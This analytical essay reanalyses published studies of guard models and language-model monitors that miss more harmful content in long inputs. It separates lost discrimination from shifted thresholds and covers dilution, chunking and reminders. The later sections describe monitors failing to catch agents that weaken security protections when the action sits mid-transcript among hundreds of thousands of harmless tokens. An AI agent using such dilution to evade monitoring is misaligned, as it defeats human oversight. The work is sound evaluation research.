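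The results of attempted remedies are consistent with a shifted threshold. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven manipulations that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and pairs of searchers working together. The only one that increased detection of rare targets was giving people short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback. It also increased false alarms, as lowering a threshold should.

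### Reusing the methods without the causes

False alarms are easier to obtain from a guard model that returns scores than from a human observer. Vigilance researchers who wanted more false alarms had to change the task or the observer's incentives, and Jerison objected in the 1970s that this might remove what they were trying to study. With a guard model's scores, an evaluator can lower the cut-off after the fact until harmless items produce enough false alarms to count, without changing the scores. If the evaluator has only verdicts, with no false alarms on short or long inputs, the problem is the same as for the observer in the table above, and the evaluator should not treat a fall in d′ as a loss of discrimination.

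Difficult harmless items, such as the nurse's question about lethal doses, are the counterpart of lures and also contribute to false alarms. The evaluator should use the same difficult items in every condition and report them separately from ordinary traffic, because d′ calculated against them measures only how well the classifier distinguishes harmful items from difficult harmless ones.

The psychometric curve also works for classifiers. An evaluator can write each harmful item in several versions, from faint hints to an explicit request, and plot the hit rate against how explicit the version is, separately for short and long inputs. If the classifier catches explicit requests as reliably in long inputs as in short ones and needs only somewhat stronger evidence for the rest, the curve has shifted sideways. If it misses a steady share of even the most explicit requests in long inputs, something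 like a lapse is more likely. For example, a program may cut off an input before the harmful passage or record "safe" when a request to the classifier times out, and neither lowering the threshold nor retraining the classifier fixes such faults.

The human causes do not apply to a classifier with fixed weights that receives each input separately. It does not tire, and it treats the millionth request exactly as it would have treated the first. It also does not start requiring stronger evidence to flag a request when harmful requests become rare, as a baggage screener does. A developer can create a similar bias by training the classifier mostly on harmless examples, but that bias is present from the first day of use.

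A long input differs from a long shift because filler can change the classifier's score directly. Hits may therefore fall as inputs get longer, much as they fall over a watch, but this similarity is not evidence of fatigue or expectation. Identifying the cause requires testing the classifier itself.

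## Guard models reading long inputs

Chen and colleagues tested guard models on both harmful and harmless passages at every input length, so their results can help show whether the models lost discrimination or only applied a higher threshold for flagging. They report the two error rates separately but do not calculate d′ or c.

The passages, some of them user prompts and others model responses, came from 17 public safety benchmarks. Wikipedia filler brought each input to one of eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words. The passage was at the start, at the end, or at one of three points in between. Each passage appeared once in randomly chosen filler and once in filler on a related topic. This produced 2,200 harmful and 1,600 harmless inputs at each length. Each length had its own sample of passages, so the short and long inputs contain comparable but not identical passages.

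Wikipedia has many articles on wars, poisons and murders. To keep such text out of the filler, Chen and colleagues ran several guard models over it and discarded any piece that any of them marked unsafe. This prevents the filler from making a harmless input harmful, but it also removes the harmless text most likely to cause false alarms, so false alarms are probably more common on ordinary long documents than in this test.

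Chen and colleagues call the hit rate "unsafe recall". They also report "safe recall", the share of harmless inputs that a model lets through, which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate. They tested 15 configurations of 13 models. On average, unsafe recall fell 50 points, from 73% at the shortest length to 23% at the longest. The paper gives the average change in safe recall as −1.3 points, but the rows of its table average to +1.3, so the minus sign appears to be a mistake.

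The average false-alarm rate is misleading here, although a steep fall in hits with steady false alarms would normally indicate lost discrimination and no shift in the threshold. Safe recall rose in 11 of the 15 configurations, and their mean false-alarm rate fell from 13.0% to 5.1%. Safe recall dropped in the other four, by as much as 32 points, which cancels most of the rise in the average.

### Outputs without a verdict

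A guard model writes its verdict as text, which a program then searches for a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". On long inputs, some models wrote text that the program could not interpret. Chen and colleagues counted every such output as an error, either a miss on a harmful input or a false alarm on a harmless one. In the four configurations where safe recall dropped, between 6.5% and 39.7% of outputs at the longest length were unparseable, compared with at most 0.3% in the other 11.

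Unparseable outputs can badly distort a diagnosis. At 32,768 words, WildGuard-7B's published rates correspond to 2 hits on 2,200 harmful inputs and 689 false alarms on 1,600 harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about −2.9. But 1,509 of its 3,800 outputs at that length were unparseable, so all 689 false alarms may be outputs with no verdict. The negative d′ therefore may not mean that WildGuard consistently scores harmless inputs above harmful ones, or that an operator could build a good classifier by reversing its verdicts. NemotronGuardV3-8B also has a negative apparent d′, about −0.9, and 1,369 unparseable outputs.

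A deployed system could not count outputs this way, because it would need to know the right answer to record the wrong one. Its operator must instead decide whether to allow or block an input when the guard model returns no verdict. If all of WildGuard's false alarms were unparseable outputs, allowing those inputs would give it almost no hits and no false alarms. Blocking them would give it a hit rate of about 37% and a false-alarm rate of about 43%. The first result looks like the effect of an extremely high threshold and the second looks like guessing, though both come from the same outputs. Neither result measures how well WildGuard's scores separate harmful from harmless inputs.

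Unparseable outputs are more like a watchkeeper's lapses of attention than like a stricter criterion or poorer discrimination. The repair is also different. An engineer could fix the output format, or read the verdict from the logits of the two labels instead of the text.

### Estimating d′ and c from the published rates

LlamaGuard3-8B returned a verdict on every input at the longest length. Between 256-word and 32,768-word inputs, the share of harmful passages it flagged fell from 66.1% to 14.5%, and the share of harmless passages it flagged fell from 7.9% to 1.8%. Since both rates fell, its threshold effectively rose.

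The hit rate fell more than a higher threshold alone can explain. From the shortest inputs to the longest, d′ falls from 1.83 to 1.05 and c rises from 0.50 to 1.58. These values and the later estimates of d′ and c do not appear in the paper. They are calculated here from its published rates, assuming that harmful and harmless scores follow normal curves with equal spread. Relative to the fixed cut-off, the mean harmful score moved 1.47 standard deviations towards "safe", about twice as far as the mean harmless score, which moved 0.70.

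To match false-alarm rates, an operator would lower the threshold on the longest inputs until LlamaGuard3 again flagged 7.9% of harmless ones. The model would then catch about 36% of harmful passages. Resetting the threshold would therefore recover about 21 of the 52 lost percentage points, but not the other 30 or so.

The split depends on the false-alarm rate chosen for the comparison. At the long-input rate of 1.8%, LlamaGuard3 would catch about 39% of harmful passages in short inputs, compared with 14.5% in long ones. Lost discrimination then accounts for about 25 percentage points of the drop and the threshold for about 27. Both contribute substantially in either calculation.

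The same arithmetic applies to nine other configurations with few or no unparseable outputs. Each cell in the middle columns gives the value at 256 words and then at 32,768 words.

| Configuration | Hits (%) | False alarms (%) | d′ | c | Hits on longest inputs after resetting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NemotronReasoning-4B | 77.2 → 14.6 | 10.8 → 1.1 | 1.99 → 1.25 | 0.25 → 1.68 | 50% |
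| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1 → 14.5 | 7.9 → 1.8 | 1.83 → 1.05 | 0.50 → 1.58 | 36% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 55.5 → 7.3 | 7.4 → 1.4 | 1.59 → 0.75 | 0.65 → 1.83 | 24% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 → 50.3 | 32.8 → 22.2 | 1.84 → 0.77 | −0.48 → 0.38 | 63% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 88.4 → 44.5 | 18.5 → 10.9 | 2.09 → 1.09 | −0.15 → 0.69 | 58% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 87.9 → 33.5 | 15.3 → 4.8 | 2.19 → 1.24 | −0.07 → 1.05 | 59% |
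| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, loose | 56.5 → 10.3 | 3.6 → 1.1 | 1.96 → 1.04 | 0.82 → 1.78 | 22% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, strict | 84.6 → 18.4 | 21.5 → 4.8 | 1.81 → 0.76 | −0.11 → 1.28 | 49% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, loose | 51.5 → 8.1 | 10.6 → 2.9 | 1.29 → 0.50 | 0.61 → 1.65 | 23% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 83.0 → 32.4 | 10.6 → 5.4 | 2.20 → 1.15 | 0.15 → 1.03 | 46% |

In every configuration, c rises and false alarms fall, which indicates that the threshold has risen relative to harmless inputs. Every configuration also loses 0.7 to 1.1 of its d′, about half on average. Resetting the threshold would recover about 20 of the 51 points lost on average, but the share recovered ranges from about a quarter to more than half.

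These estimates depend on assuming normal curves with equal spread, but a cruder comparison avoids that assumption. Randomly discarding some of a model's flags imitates a higher threshold and lowers hits and false alarms in the same proportion. Raising the threshold should do better, because it removes the flagged inputs with the lowest scores. If a model does worse on long inputs than random discarding would on short ones, a higher threshold cannot be the whole explanation.

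Randomly discarding about a third of PolyGuard's flags on the shortest inputs would lower its false-alarm rate to 22%, the rate on long inputs, and leave a hit rate of 62%. Its actual hit rate on the longest inputs was worse, at 50%. For LlamaGuard3 the two hit rates are almost the same, 14.7% and 14.5%, so this comparison does not settle whether it lost discrimination. But for a higher threshold alone to explain its results, the scores of the short inputs it flagged would have to be useless for telling real hits from false alarms, which is unlikely in a classifier that works at all.

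### Two thresholds on one judgement

Qwen3Guard-Gen provides a better check because it has two thresholds. Its three labels are safe, controversial and unsafe. A controversial verdict counts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. Everything flagged in loose mode is therefore also flagged in strict mode, so switching from loose to strict works like lowering a cut-off.

The way the developers made the middle label supports this reading. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) states that doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made a model more permissive about borderline cases. The team then trained pairs of models on different mixes, one inclined to label examples "unsafe" and the other "safe", and assigned the label "controversial" to examples on which the two models disagreed. The controversial examples are thus those between a low threshold and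 a high one.

The choice of mode has a large effect on F1 even on short text. On the Aegis benchmark of user prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model has an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, the same model has an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The two benchmarks label borderline content differently.

In Chen and colleagues' test of Qwen3Guard-Gen, loose mode on the shortest inputs caught 56.5% of harmful passages with a false-alarm rate of 3.6%. Strict mode on the longest inputs caught 33.5% with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. Both rates are worse in the second case, which a change of threshold alone cannot cause, so the model must have lost discrimination, whatever the shape of its score distributions. At a false-alarm rate of 4.8%, it would have caught at least 56.5% of harmful passages in the shortest inputs, so the loss at that rate is at least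 23 percentage points.

ShieldGemma-9B flagged no passages, harmful or harmless, at 16,384 or 32,768 words, so its flag rates at those lengths cannot distinguish lost discrimination from a shifted threshold. A correction for extreme rates would give a d′ close to zero, but almost entirely because of the correction itself. The model's scores might still rank harmful passages above harmless ones, with all of them below the cut-off, or the scores might have become useless. At 4,096 words, the model still flagged 6.7% of harmful passages and 0.8% of harmless ones, and d′ was about 0.9, down from 1.5 on the shortest inputs. Some discrimination had therefore probably been lost before the model stopped flagging anything, though this estimate is based on only 13 false alarms.

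### Dilution and absolute length

Adding filler makes the input longer and also makes the harmful passage a smaller part of it, which Chen and colleagues call dilution. To separate the two effects, they made a second set of inputs by repeating the harmful passage until it filled the whole length. These inputs are just as long but contain no filler to dilute the harm.

With filler, the average hit rate fell from 76.0% at 256 words to 25.1% at 32,768, a drop of about 51 points. These averages exclude the two loose modes, so they differ slightly from the 73% and 23% above. With repeated passages, where there is no dilution, the rate fell about 18 points, from 85.4% to 67.5%. That leaves about 33 of the 51 points attributable to dilution. Hits also fell steadily as the harmful passage's share of the input shrank. Among user prompts, the models caught 73.7% when the passage made up at least half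 of the words and 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%.

The control shows that dilution is the main reason hits fall, but not whether dilution lowers discrimination or raises the effective threshold. It contains only harmful passages, so it has no false-alarm rate. Repeating harmless passages in the same way would provide one. If a nurse's question about lethal doses scored higher as it filled more of the input, repetition would be raising scores for harmless passages too, and some of the extra hits from repeating harmful passages would come with more false alarms.

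The comparison of related and random filler has the same gap. Models caught 1.7 to 4.5 points more of the harmful passages when the filler was on a related topic. Chen and colleagues call this priming, and suggest that related text keeps the model alert to risk. But the effect could also come from a lower threshold, in which case models might also flag a harmless passage about medicines more often when it is surrounded by articles on medicines.

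The harmful passage's position in the input matters more than the topic of the filler. Models caught more harmful passages at the start or end of an input than in the middle. For user prompts, the difference grew from 6.7 points at 256 words to 30.9 at 16,384. At each length, the inputs contain the same amount of filler wherever the passage is, so an equal drop in every score would not produce the difference. An operator doesn't know in advance where a harmful passage will be, so they have to use one threshold for all positions. Even if harmless passages also score lower in the middle, mixing the positions spreads out the scores of both groups, which reduces discrimination.

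There is other evidence that length causes harm without dilution. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) gave general-purpose language models problems in mathematics, question answering and programming. They put the information needed for the answer at the start, the question at the end and irrelevant text in between. With the input extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still copy the relevant text word for word in 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on such problems fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the text in between was blank space, and even when the researchers masked it so that the model could not attend to it.

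Those results fit the 18-point drop for repeated passages, which dilution cannot explain. They do not show that length matters as much for guard models as it did for these problems, which often required several steps of reasoning. The effect also varied widely between models, and Gemini's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose by 6 to 9 points when blank space was added.

Hits also fall when the filler is not from Wikipedia. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on six guard models with 800 passages and three other kinds of filler. Between the shortest and longest inputs, hits fell by 41 points with real chatbot conversations, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese text. They do not report false alarms by length for these fillers, so the results confirm the drop in hits but do not help diagnose it.

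### Attention and margins

Attention determines how much each earlier piece of text influences a language model's next token, by distributing a total weight of 1 over the input. Chen and colleagues measured how much weight six guard models gave to the harmful passage when they produced their verdict. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, this weight fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, while the weight on the filler grew. Input length grew 128-fold, much more than the weight fell, so the models still gave the harmful passage far more weight per word than the filler. The weight did not fall when the input consisted of repeated harmful passages.

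The margin between the unsafe and safe labels followed the same pattern. It generally shifted towards "safe", but this shift disappeared when the inputs repeated the harmful passage. Across the 48 combinations of six models and eight lengths, more attention to the harmful passage correlated with a higher margin (0.65 after removing the effect of length), and a higher margin correlated with more hits (0.83). Chen and colleagues say these correlations are consistent with a causal chain from attention to margin to verdict, but do not prove one.

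Chen and colleagues also changed the model's attention directly, in inputs of 8,192 words or more. Attention comes from many separate components, called heads, and a small share of them accounted for much of the model's ability to pick out the harmful passage. When the most selective 5% of heads were made to give the passage eight times as much attention, hits rose by 6.4 points. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

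Showing the models only the harmful passage had a much larger effect. The six models caught 47.8% of harmful passages with the whole input visible, and 70.2% when Chen and colleagues masked all the filler. When the researchers instead showed an equal amount of filler in place of the passage, the rate fell to 24.0%, so shortening the visible text was not enough to restore detection.

The 24% is in effect a false-alarm rate, because the only visible text in those inputs was Wikipedia text that several guard models had already passed as safe. Its size suggests that masking most of an input may itself disturb the scores. Chen and colleagues did not run the test on harmless passages. If showing only the nurse's question also made a guard model more likely to flag it, then part of the rise from 47.8% to 70.2% would be due to a shifted threshold.

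The published margins also cover only harmful passages. The false alarms in the table above imply that harmless margins fell too in most models, but by fewer standard deviations. Simple dilution would produce this pattern. If filler pulls every score towards that of plain Wikipedia text, harmful passages move further because they start further away. Dilution would also reduce d′, because it would shrink the gap between harmful and harmless scores more than their spread. Some of the spread comes from differences in the filler and from noise in the model, which filler does not dilute.

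Margins for the harmless passages would make it possible to test this account and to compare detection rates at a matched false-alarm rate by direct count, without estimating d′. They would also show whether ShieldGemma's scores separate harmful from harmless passages, even if none crosses the cut-off. For models with unparseable outputs, they would provide a score for every input. Chen and colleagues had already run the models on harmless inputs, so measuring the margins would take little extra work.

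### A guard whose AUC fell

kNNGuard classifies a prompt by comparing a language model's internal activations on it with those on 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples, then looking at the labels of the most similar ones. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, measured the guard's AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, on prompts from a content-moderation benchmark. Averaged over two language models, the AUC of the activation scores was 0.742 for prompts of up to 256 tokens and 0.554 for prompts of more than 1,000, close to the 0.5 of random scores.

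kNNGuard therefore lost discrimination. But the information needed to tell the prompts apart was still in the activations. All the reference examples were short, and activations shift as inputs get longer. When Ronchetti compared long prompts with long examples instead, AUC on long prompts rose to 0.722. Scoring the prompt at every 256th token and combining the results raised it to 0.828, higher than the original AUC on short prompts. Lost discrimination is therefore lost only for the scores a classifier currently produces, and a better way of computing them may restore it without any training.

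These prompts were already long, whereas Chen and colleagues lengthened theirs with filler. The harm in these prompts was also spread throughout. Ronchetti tested a second scoring method on the first, middle and last 256 tokens of each long prompt separately, and each part alone gave an AUC above 0.8. Dilution may therefore matter less in some real long prompts than in tests that hide one harmful passage in thousands of harmless words. A long document with one malicious paragraph is closer to those tests.

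### Whether there is a threshold to reset

The recovery estimates in the table assume that an operator can set the threshold anywhere. That may not hold for guard models that reason in writing before giving a verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of one such guard's scores were at 0 or 1. When false alarms were limited to 1%, that guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. A guard that gave a label without written reasoning had scores spread over the whole range.

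Two models in the table, NemotronReasoning-4B and GuardReasoner-8B, also write out their reasoning. If their scores are similarly extreme, resetting the threshold may not produce the hit rates of 50% and 58%, because no threshold would separate most harmful inputs from most harmless ones. Their rates would still show that the criterion had shifted, but an operator would have to change it another way, such as by rewording the instruction or asking the model for a graded rating. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a guard model trained to give a continuous risk score that matches the severity of the content, so operators can choose thresholds that suit their own policies.

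### Splitting long inputs into chunks

Splitting a long input into chunks counters dilution, unless a chunk boundary cuts through the harmful passage. Chen and colleagues use chunks of 64 to 512 words and flag the whole input if the guard model flags any chunk.

If a guard model flags a harmless chunk with probability f, and the N chunks of an input are independent, the probability of flagging the whole input under this rule is

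1 − (1 − f)^N

When f is 1%, the false-alarm rate is about 4% for an input of four chunks, about 47% for 64 chunks and more than 99% for 512. However, chunks of the same document are not independent. A toxicology textbook may trigger false alarms in dozens of chunks and a novel in none. This clustering means fewer documents contain at least one false alarm, so the formula overstates the rate for a given average f.

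Chen and colleagues measured the actual increase, averaged over six guard models. The false-alarm rate was 14% for 256-word inputs read as one chunk. It rose to 35% when they cut 32,768-word inputs into 64 chunks, and to 75% when they cut them into 512. If every chunk had a 14% chance of being flagged, the formula would predict false alarms on almost every input of 64 chunks. The measured rates are much lower because nearly all the chunks contain only filtered Wikipedia text. If this filler caused all the additional false alarms, the models flagged only about 0.2% to 0.4% of filler chunks. Ordinary documents have not been filtered this way, so they will probably cause more false alarms.

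Holding the overall false-alarm rate steady requires a higher threshold for each chunk. To keep it at 5% over 64 independent chunks, the guard model may flag only 0.08% of harmless chunks. A model with a d′ of 2.93, which catches 90% of harmful passages at a false-alarm rate of 5%, would catch only about 41% at that threshold. Reading each chunk separately preserves the model's discrimination on short text, but the any-chunk rule makes discrimination much worse for the input as a whole.

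Chunking therefore does not obviously beat a lower threshold on the whole input. In their main evaluation, Chen and colleagues chose the chunk size for each length and type of text, and also kept any "unsafe" verdict that the model gave on the whole input. Averaged over six models and all lengths, F1 rose from 0.65 to 0.82 and the false-alarm rate rose from 17% to 29%. The published F1 and precision imply that the hit rate rose from roughly 54% to 84%. If scores follow normal curves, as is usually assumed, lowering the threshold on whole inputs until 29% of harmless ones were flagged would have raised the hit rate to about 70%. By this rough estimate, which treats the six models as one, about half of the gain in hits came from better discrimination and half from a lower effective threshold.

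Chen and colleagues selected the chunk sizes that gave the highest F1 on a test set in which 58% of inputs were harmful. When harmful inputs are rare, the same false-alarm rate lowers precision much more, so selecting chunk sizes for that setting would favour fewer, larger chunks.

Unparseable outputs complicate this comparison as well. On another set of inputs, consisting of model responses padded to as much as 16,000 words, chunking raised F1 from 0.54 to 0.76 while the false-alarm rate fell from 24.9% to 23.7%. Chunking never withdraws an "unsafe" verdict on the whole input, so it cannot remove a genuine false alarm. The fall must come from inputs on which the model first gave no usable verdict and then gave one on the shorter chunks. Some of the gain in hits probably has the same source, so this result is weaker evidence of better discrimination than more hits with fewer false alarms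 would normally be.

Other ways of combining the scores reduce the influence of an unusual score from a single chunk. Ronchetti averaged the two highest window scores, which gave an AUC of 0.828 on long prompts, compared with 0.815 for the highest score alone. This difference is small enough to be due to chance.

*RST-Guarder* (Zhang and Wan, 2026) uses the structure of long model responses to classify them and needs no further training. A parser based on rhetorical structure theory first identifies how the parts of a response relate to each other, for example when one passage gives the background to another or contrasts with it. A guard model scores each segment, and the method combines the scores step by step according to these relations. A sentence describing how a poison works could in principle count for less when the surrounding text explains how to treat the victim, whereas the any-chunk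 rule would flag the response because of that sentence alone.

Zhang and Wan report that RST-Guarder detected harmful content better than existing guard models on several benchmarks and significantly reduced false positives. If both improvements hold for the same model on the same inputs, a changed threshold cannot explain them. The combined scores must then separate harmful from harmless responses better than the guard model's score for the whole text.

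## Language-model monitors of long agent transcripts

An AI agent that writes software for hours leaves a transcript far longer than any input in the guard-model tests above. In *Classifier Context Rot* (May 2026), Martin and Roger reported that coding-agent transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier tests of monitors rarely went beyond 100,000. They tested three leading models of the time as monitors: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models missed subtly harmful actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity than when the same actions appeared alone.

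The monitors answered only yes or no and rarely flagged harmless transcripts. Both features suit daily use, but together they make it very hard to tell whether the monitors lost discrimination or their threshold for flagging rose.

### How often the monitors missed harmful actions

Martin and Roger did the research in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which makes Opus 4.6. Their prompt for the monitors resembled one that Anthropic uses to review transcripts automatically. In it, they listed kinds of harmful behaviour, described legitimate activities that the monitor should not flag, and asked for a suspicious but balanced reading. Each monitor had to begin its answer with "true" or "false".

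The test with obvious harm used long, harmless transcripts of a coding agent at work, with a plainly malicious action added to one of the agent's commands. The test with subtle harm used transcripts from MonitorBench, a set made for testing monitors, in which the agent weakens a security protection. These were lengthened by adding harmless transcripts either before them or both before and after.

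All three models missed the obvious actions much more often in long transcripts than in short ones, and none caught them all. The subtle actions were even harder to catch. When about 600,000 tokens of harmless activity surrounded the action, the detection rate fell to 5% for a monitor that answered without extended reasoning. The rate fell much less for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning.

The range from 2 to 30 exaggerates the differences between monitors, because the ratio depends heavily on a monitor's miss rate on short transcripts. A monitor whose miss rate rises thirtyfold can have missed at most 3.3% of the short transcripts, since its miss rate on long ones cannot exceed 100%. For example, a rise from 1% to 30% is thirtyfold, while a rise from 30% to 60% is twofold. If scores are normally distributed and the threshold is fixed, the average score of harmful transcripts falls by 1.8 standard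 deviations in the first case and 0.8 in the second, so the underlying change is only a little over twice as large in the first.

Low miss rates are also hard to estimate. If a monitor misses 2 of 100 short transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%. Any ratio with this miss rate in the denominator is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 30.

### Too few false alarms to count

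Martin and Roger adjusted the instruction slightly for each model to keep false alarms below 2% on harmless transcripts. They did not measure the rate precisely, so they consider comparisons of one model across transcript lengths more reliable than comparisons between models. A 2% ceiling is enough to show that a monitor is usable, but not to diagnose why it degrades, because very different explanations are consistent with a rate below 2%.

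Suppose a hypothetical monitor catches 95% of harmful actions in short transcripts and flags 2% of harmless ones, giving a d′ of 3.70 and a c of 0.20. In long transcripts it catches only 40%. The table shows what four possible false-alarm rates on long transcripts would imply, assuming normal curves with equal spread. The numbers do not describe any of the three models.

| Harmless long transcripts flagged | d′ | c | Hits with the threshold reset to 2% false alarms | False alarms expected in 300 harmless transcripts | Chance of seeing none |
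|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 | 15% | 30 | almost zero |
| 2% | 1.80 | 1.15 | 40% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 2.84 | 1.67 | 78% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.004% (1 in 26,000) | 3.70 | 2.10 | 95% | 0.01 | 99% |

If only the threshold has moved, the monitor flags about 1 in 26,000 harmless transcripts. If the scores of harmless transcripts haven't changed, it still flags 1 in 50. An evaluator with 300 long harmless transcripts could easily distinguish these two rates, but could not distinguish 1 in 26,000 from 1 in 1,000, because the most likely number of flags is zero at both. At 1 in 1,000, the monitor has lost almost a quarter of its d′, and resetting the threshold would bring the hit rate back to 78% instead of 95%.

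An evaluator needs many more harmless transcripts to rule out a lower false-alarm rate. If a monitor flags none of 150 harmless transcripts, the evaluator can exclude a rate of 2% with 95% confidence. Excluding 0.1% takes about 3,000 transcripts without a false alarm. At 800,000 tokens each, that is 2.4 billion tokens for one model with one instruction. Excluding 1 in 26,000 would take about 78,000 transcripts.

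More harmful transcripts would hardly improve the estimate of d′. With 200 harmful transcripts, a hit rate of 40% is uncertain by about ±7 percentage points, which changes d′ by less than 0.2. In the last three rows of the table, differences in the false-alarm rate alone change d′ by as much as 1.9.

Correcting a false-alarm count of zero would reproduce the artefact from the vigilance studies. With no false alarms on 300 transcripts, the log-linear correction gives a d′ of about 2.7, which is one unit too low if only the threshold has moved.

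These calculations also treat the transcripts as independent. An evaluator who makes long transcripts by joining shorter ones may use the same session many times. If that session contains something that looks suspicious, it can cause a false alarm in every long transcript that includes it, so 300 assembled transcripts may provide much less information than 300 independent ones.

Comparing hit rates takes fewer tokens at a false-alarm rate high enough to measure. The evaluator could loosen the instruction until the monitor flags about 2% of long harmless transcripts, then measure how many harmful ones it catches. Ten false alarms in 500 transcripts give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.0% to 3.6%, which determines d′ to within about 0.3. This requires 400 million tokens, a sixth of the number needed to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. With graded scores, the evaluator would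 not need to search for the right wording.

### Evidence that needs no false alarms

One result in *Classifier Context Rot* is evidence about discrimination even without a count of false alarms. When Martin and Roger moved an obvious harmful action to different places in the transcript, the monitors were worst at detecting it in the middle. The effect was stronger without extended reasoning.

The harmless version of such a transcript contains no harmful action, so it has no position either. The same false-alarm rate therefore applies to every position, and it cancels out when one subtracts one d′ from another:

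d′(end) − d′(middle) = z(hit rate at the end) − z(hit rate in the middle)

If a monitor caught 80% of the actions near the end of a transcript and 40% in the middle, its d′ would be 1.1 lower in the middle, whether it flagged 2% of harmless transcripts or 1 in 26,000. As with the guard models, a threshold that depends only on length cannot produce this difference.

This reasoning relies on comparing positions within long transcripts, so it does not show how much discrimination the monitor lost between short and long ones. It is also weaker for the subtle actions, because those transcripts contain a whole episode of agent activity whose harmless parts may look more suspicious in one place than in another. A monitor that skips part of the text would show the same pattern as one that reads everything but judges the middle less accurately.

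In *Context Rot*, a report from the database company Chroma, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) found that models do worse as inputs grow, even on deliberately simple tasks such as copying out a series of repeated words. Copying requires no decision about whether to flag anything, so a stricter criterion cannot explain the mistakes, and this is another reason to expect some lost ability in monitors. But the decline was uneven and often surprising, so it is risky to predict a monitor's losses from a copying test.

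### What reminders may have changed

Martin and Roger noticed that the monitors could identify the obvious harmful actions if the transcript ended right after them. So after each of the agent's tool calls, the commands it uses to run other programs, they inserted a reminder to look for malicious actions. The monitors then caught more of the obvious actions, but the reminders did not help with the subtle ones, which had 300,000 tokens of harmless activity on either side.

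A reminder may make the monitor examine the latest command more carefully, which would improve discrimination. It may also make the monitor more likely to answer "true" regardless of the command. The second possibility should be taken seriously because Martin and Roger reworded the instruction to keep false alarms low, which works only if wording affects how readily a monitor flags.

The reminders helped only with obvious actions, which is some evidence that they improved attention to obvious harm rather than merely lowering the threshold, but does not establish it. If they had only lowered the threshold by one standard deviation, hits on obvious actions might have risen from 40% to 77%, and hits on subtle ones from 5% to 26%. A test with 100 transcripts would probably detect the second increase. But if the monitor had caught only 0.5% of the subtle actions to begin with, the same change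 would have raised its hits to about 6%, which a small test could miss.

Testing the monitor on harmless transcripts of the same length, with the same reminders, would settle the matter much faster. Lowering the threshold by one standard deviation raises a false-alarm rate of 2% to about 15%, an increase large enough to detect with 100 transcripts. A rate of 0.1% would rise to 1.8%, and 1 in 26,000 to about 1 in 630.

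On these figures, a reminder that only lowers the monitor's threshold can be a good repair if long transcripts had raised that threshold, because it would restore the hit rate while adding few false alarms. But if the monitor had lost discrimination while its false-alarm rate stayed at 2%, the same reminder would make it flag one harmless transcript in seven.

### Repeated checks, longer reasoning and training

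Martin and Roger also ran the monitor at several points during a session, each time on everything the agent had done so far. More frequent checks caught more harmful actions. They attribute this to recency, since a check may come soon after the harmful action, and the position results support this explanation.

Repetition alone could produce part of the gain, because every check after a harmful action gives the monitor another chance to flag it. If each of ten later checks had an independent 10% chance of catching the action, the monitor would catch 65% of such actions without judging any single transcript better than before. As with chunks, harmless sessions also get more chances to be flagged. If each check wrongly flagged 2% of them, ten independent checks would flag 18%. The true figure is lower, because successive checks read mostly the same text.

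Running the monitor on the finished transcript as many times as in the spaced checks could separate the effect of recency from that of repetition. Any additional hits from the spaced checks would come from their timing. The false-alarm rate should be calculated per session rather than per check, because a single flag is enough for an operator to investigate the session.

Some of Chen and colleagues' chunking results leave the same question open. Their method raised average recall from 74% to 100% on one test set and from 65% to 81% on another, but both sets contained only attacks, so these results can't show whether false alarms also increased.

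Longer reasoning usually raised hits in Martin and Roger's tests, but Opus 4.6 did not use a larger reasoning budget when it had one, and GPT-5.4 gained nothing from one on the subtle actions that followed harmless activity. Longer reasoning could help a monitor connect an action with the rules it breaks, but it could also turn up more grounds for suspicion in any transcript, harmless or not. Like the reminders, it therefore needs to be tested on long harmless transcripts.

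Finally, they trained GPT-4.1 on monitoring tasks of 65,000 tokens. One training set paired real transcripts containing short, inserted synthetic attacks with the instruction used in the evaluation. Training on this set greatly improved results on the very similar test with obvious actions, but the improvement on subtle actions was not statistically significant. Another set, unrelated to coding, had the model read artificial logs, such as corporate spending records, and apply a policy about who needed approval for what. After this training, the model did slightly better on obvious actions and worse on subtle ones. Making the logs more varied did not help.

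A lower threshold alone would have raised hits on both tests, so the opposite results after training on logs suggest that the scores themselves changed. The large gain from the synthetic attacks is more ambiguous. Martin and Roger take it as evidence that models can classify long transcripts better than they normally do, but they also think the training mainly made the model more sensitive to commands that look out of place. Such a model might also flag unusual but harmless commands more often.

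### Conclusions that hold under either diagnosis

An operator who uses one of these monitors with this instruction will miss more harmful actions in long transcripts, whatever the cause, so tests on short transcripts overstate how many the monitor will catch in long ones. Both conclusions concern hits at a fixed setting, which Martin and Roger measured directly.

Martin and Roger make the stronger claim that models "fail to notice" dangerous actions. A monitor might instead detect an action and still answer "false" because the rest of a long session looks so ordinary. Both failures would produce the same answer, but a different instruction for long transcripts might fix the second, reducing the need for the better training that Martin and Roger hope for.

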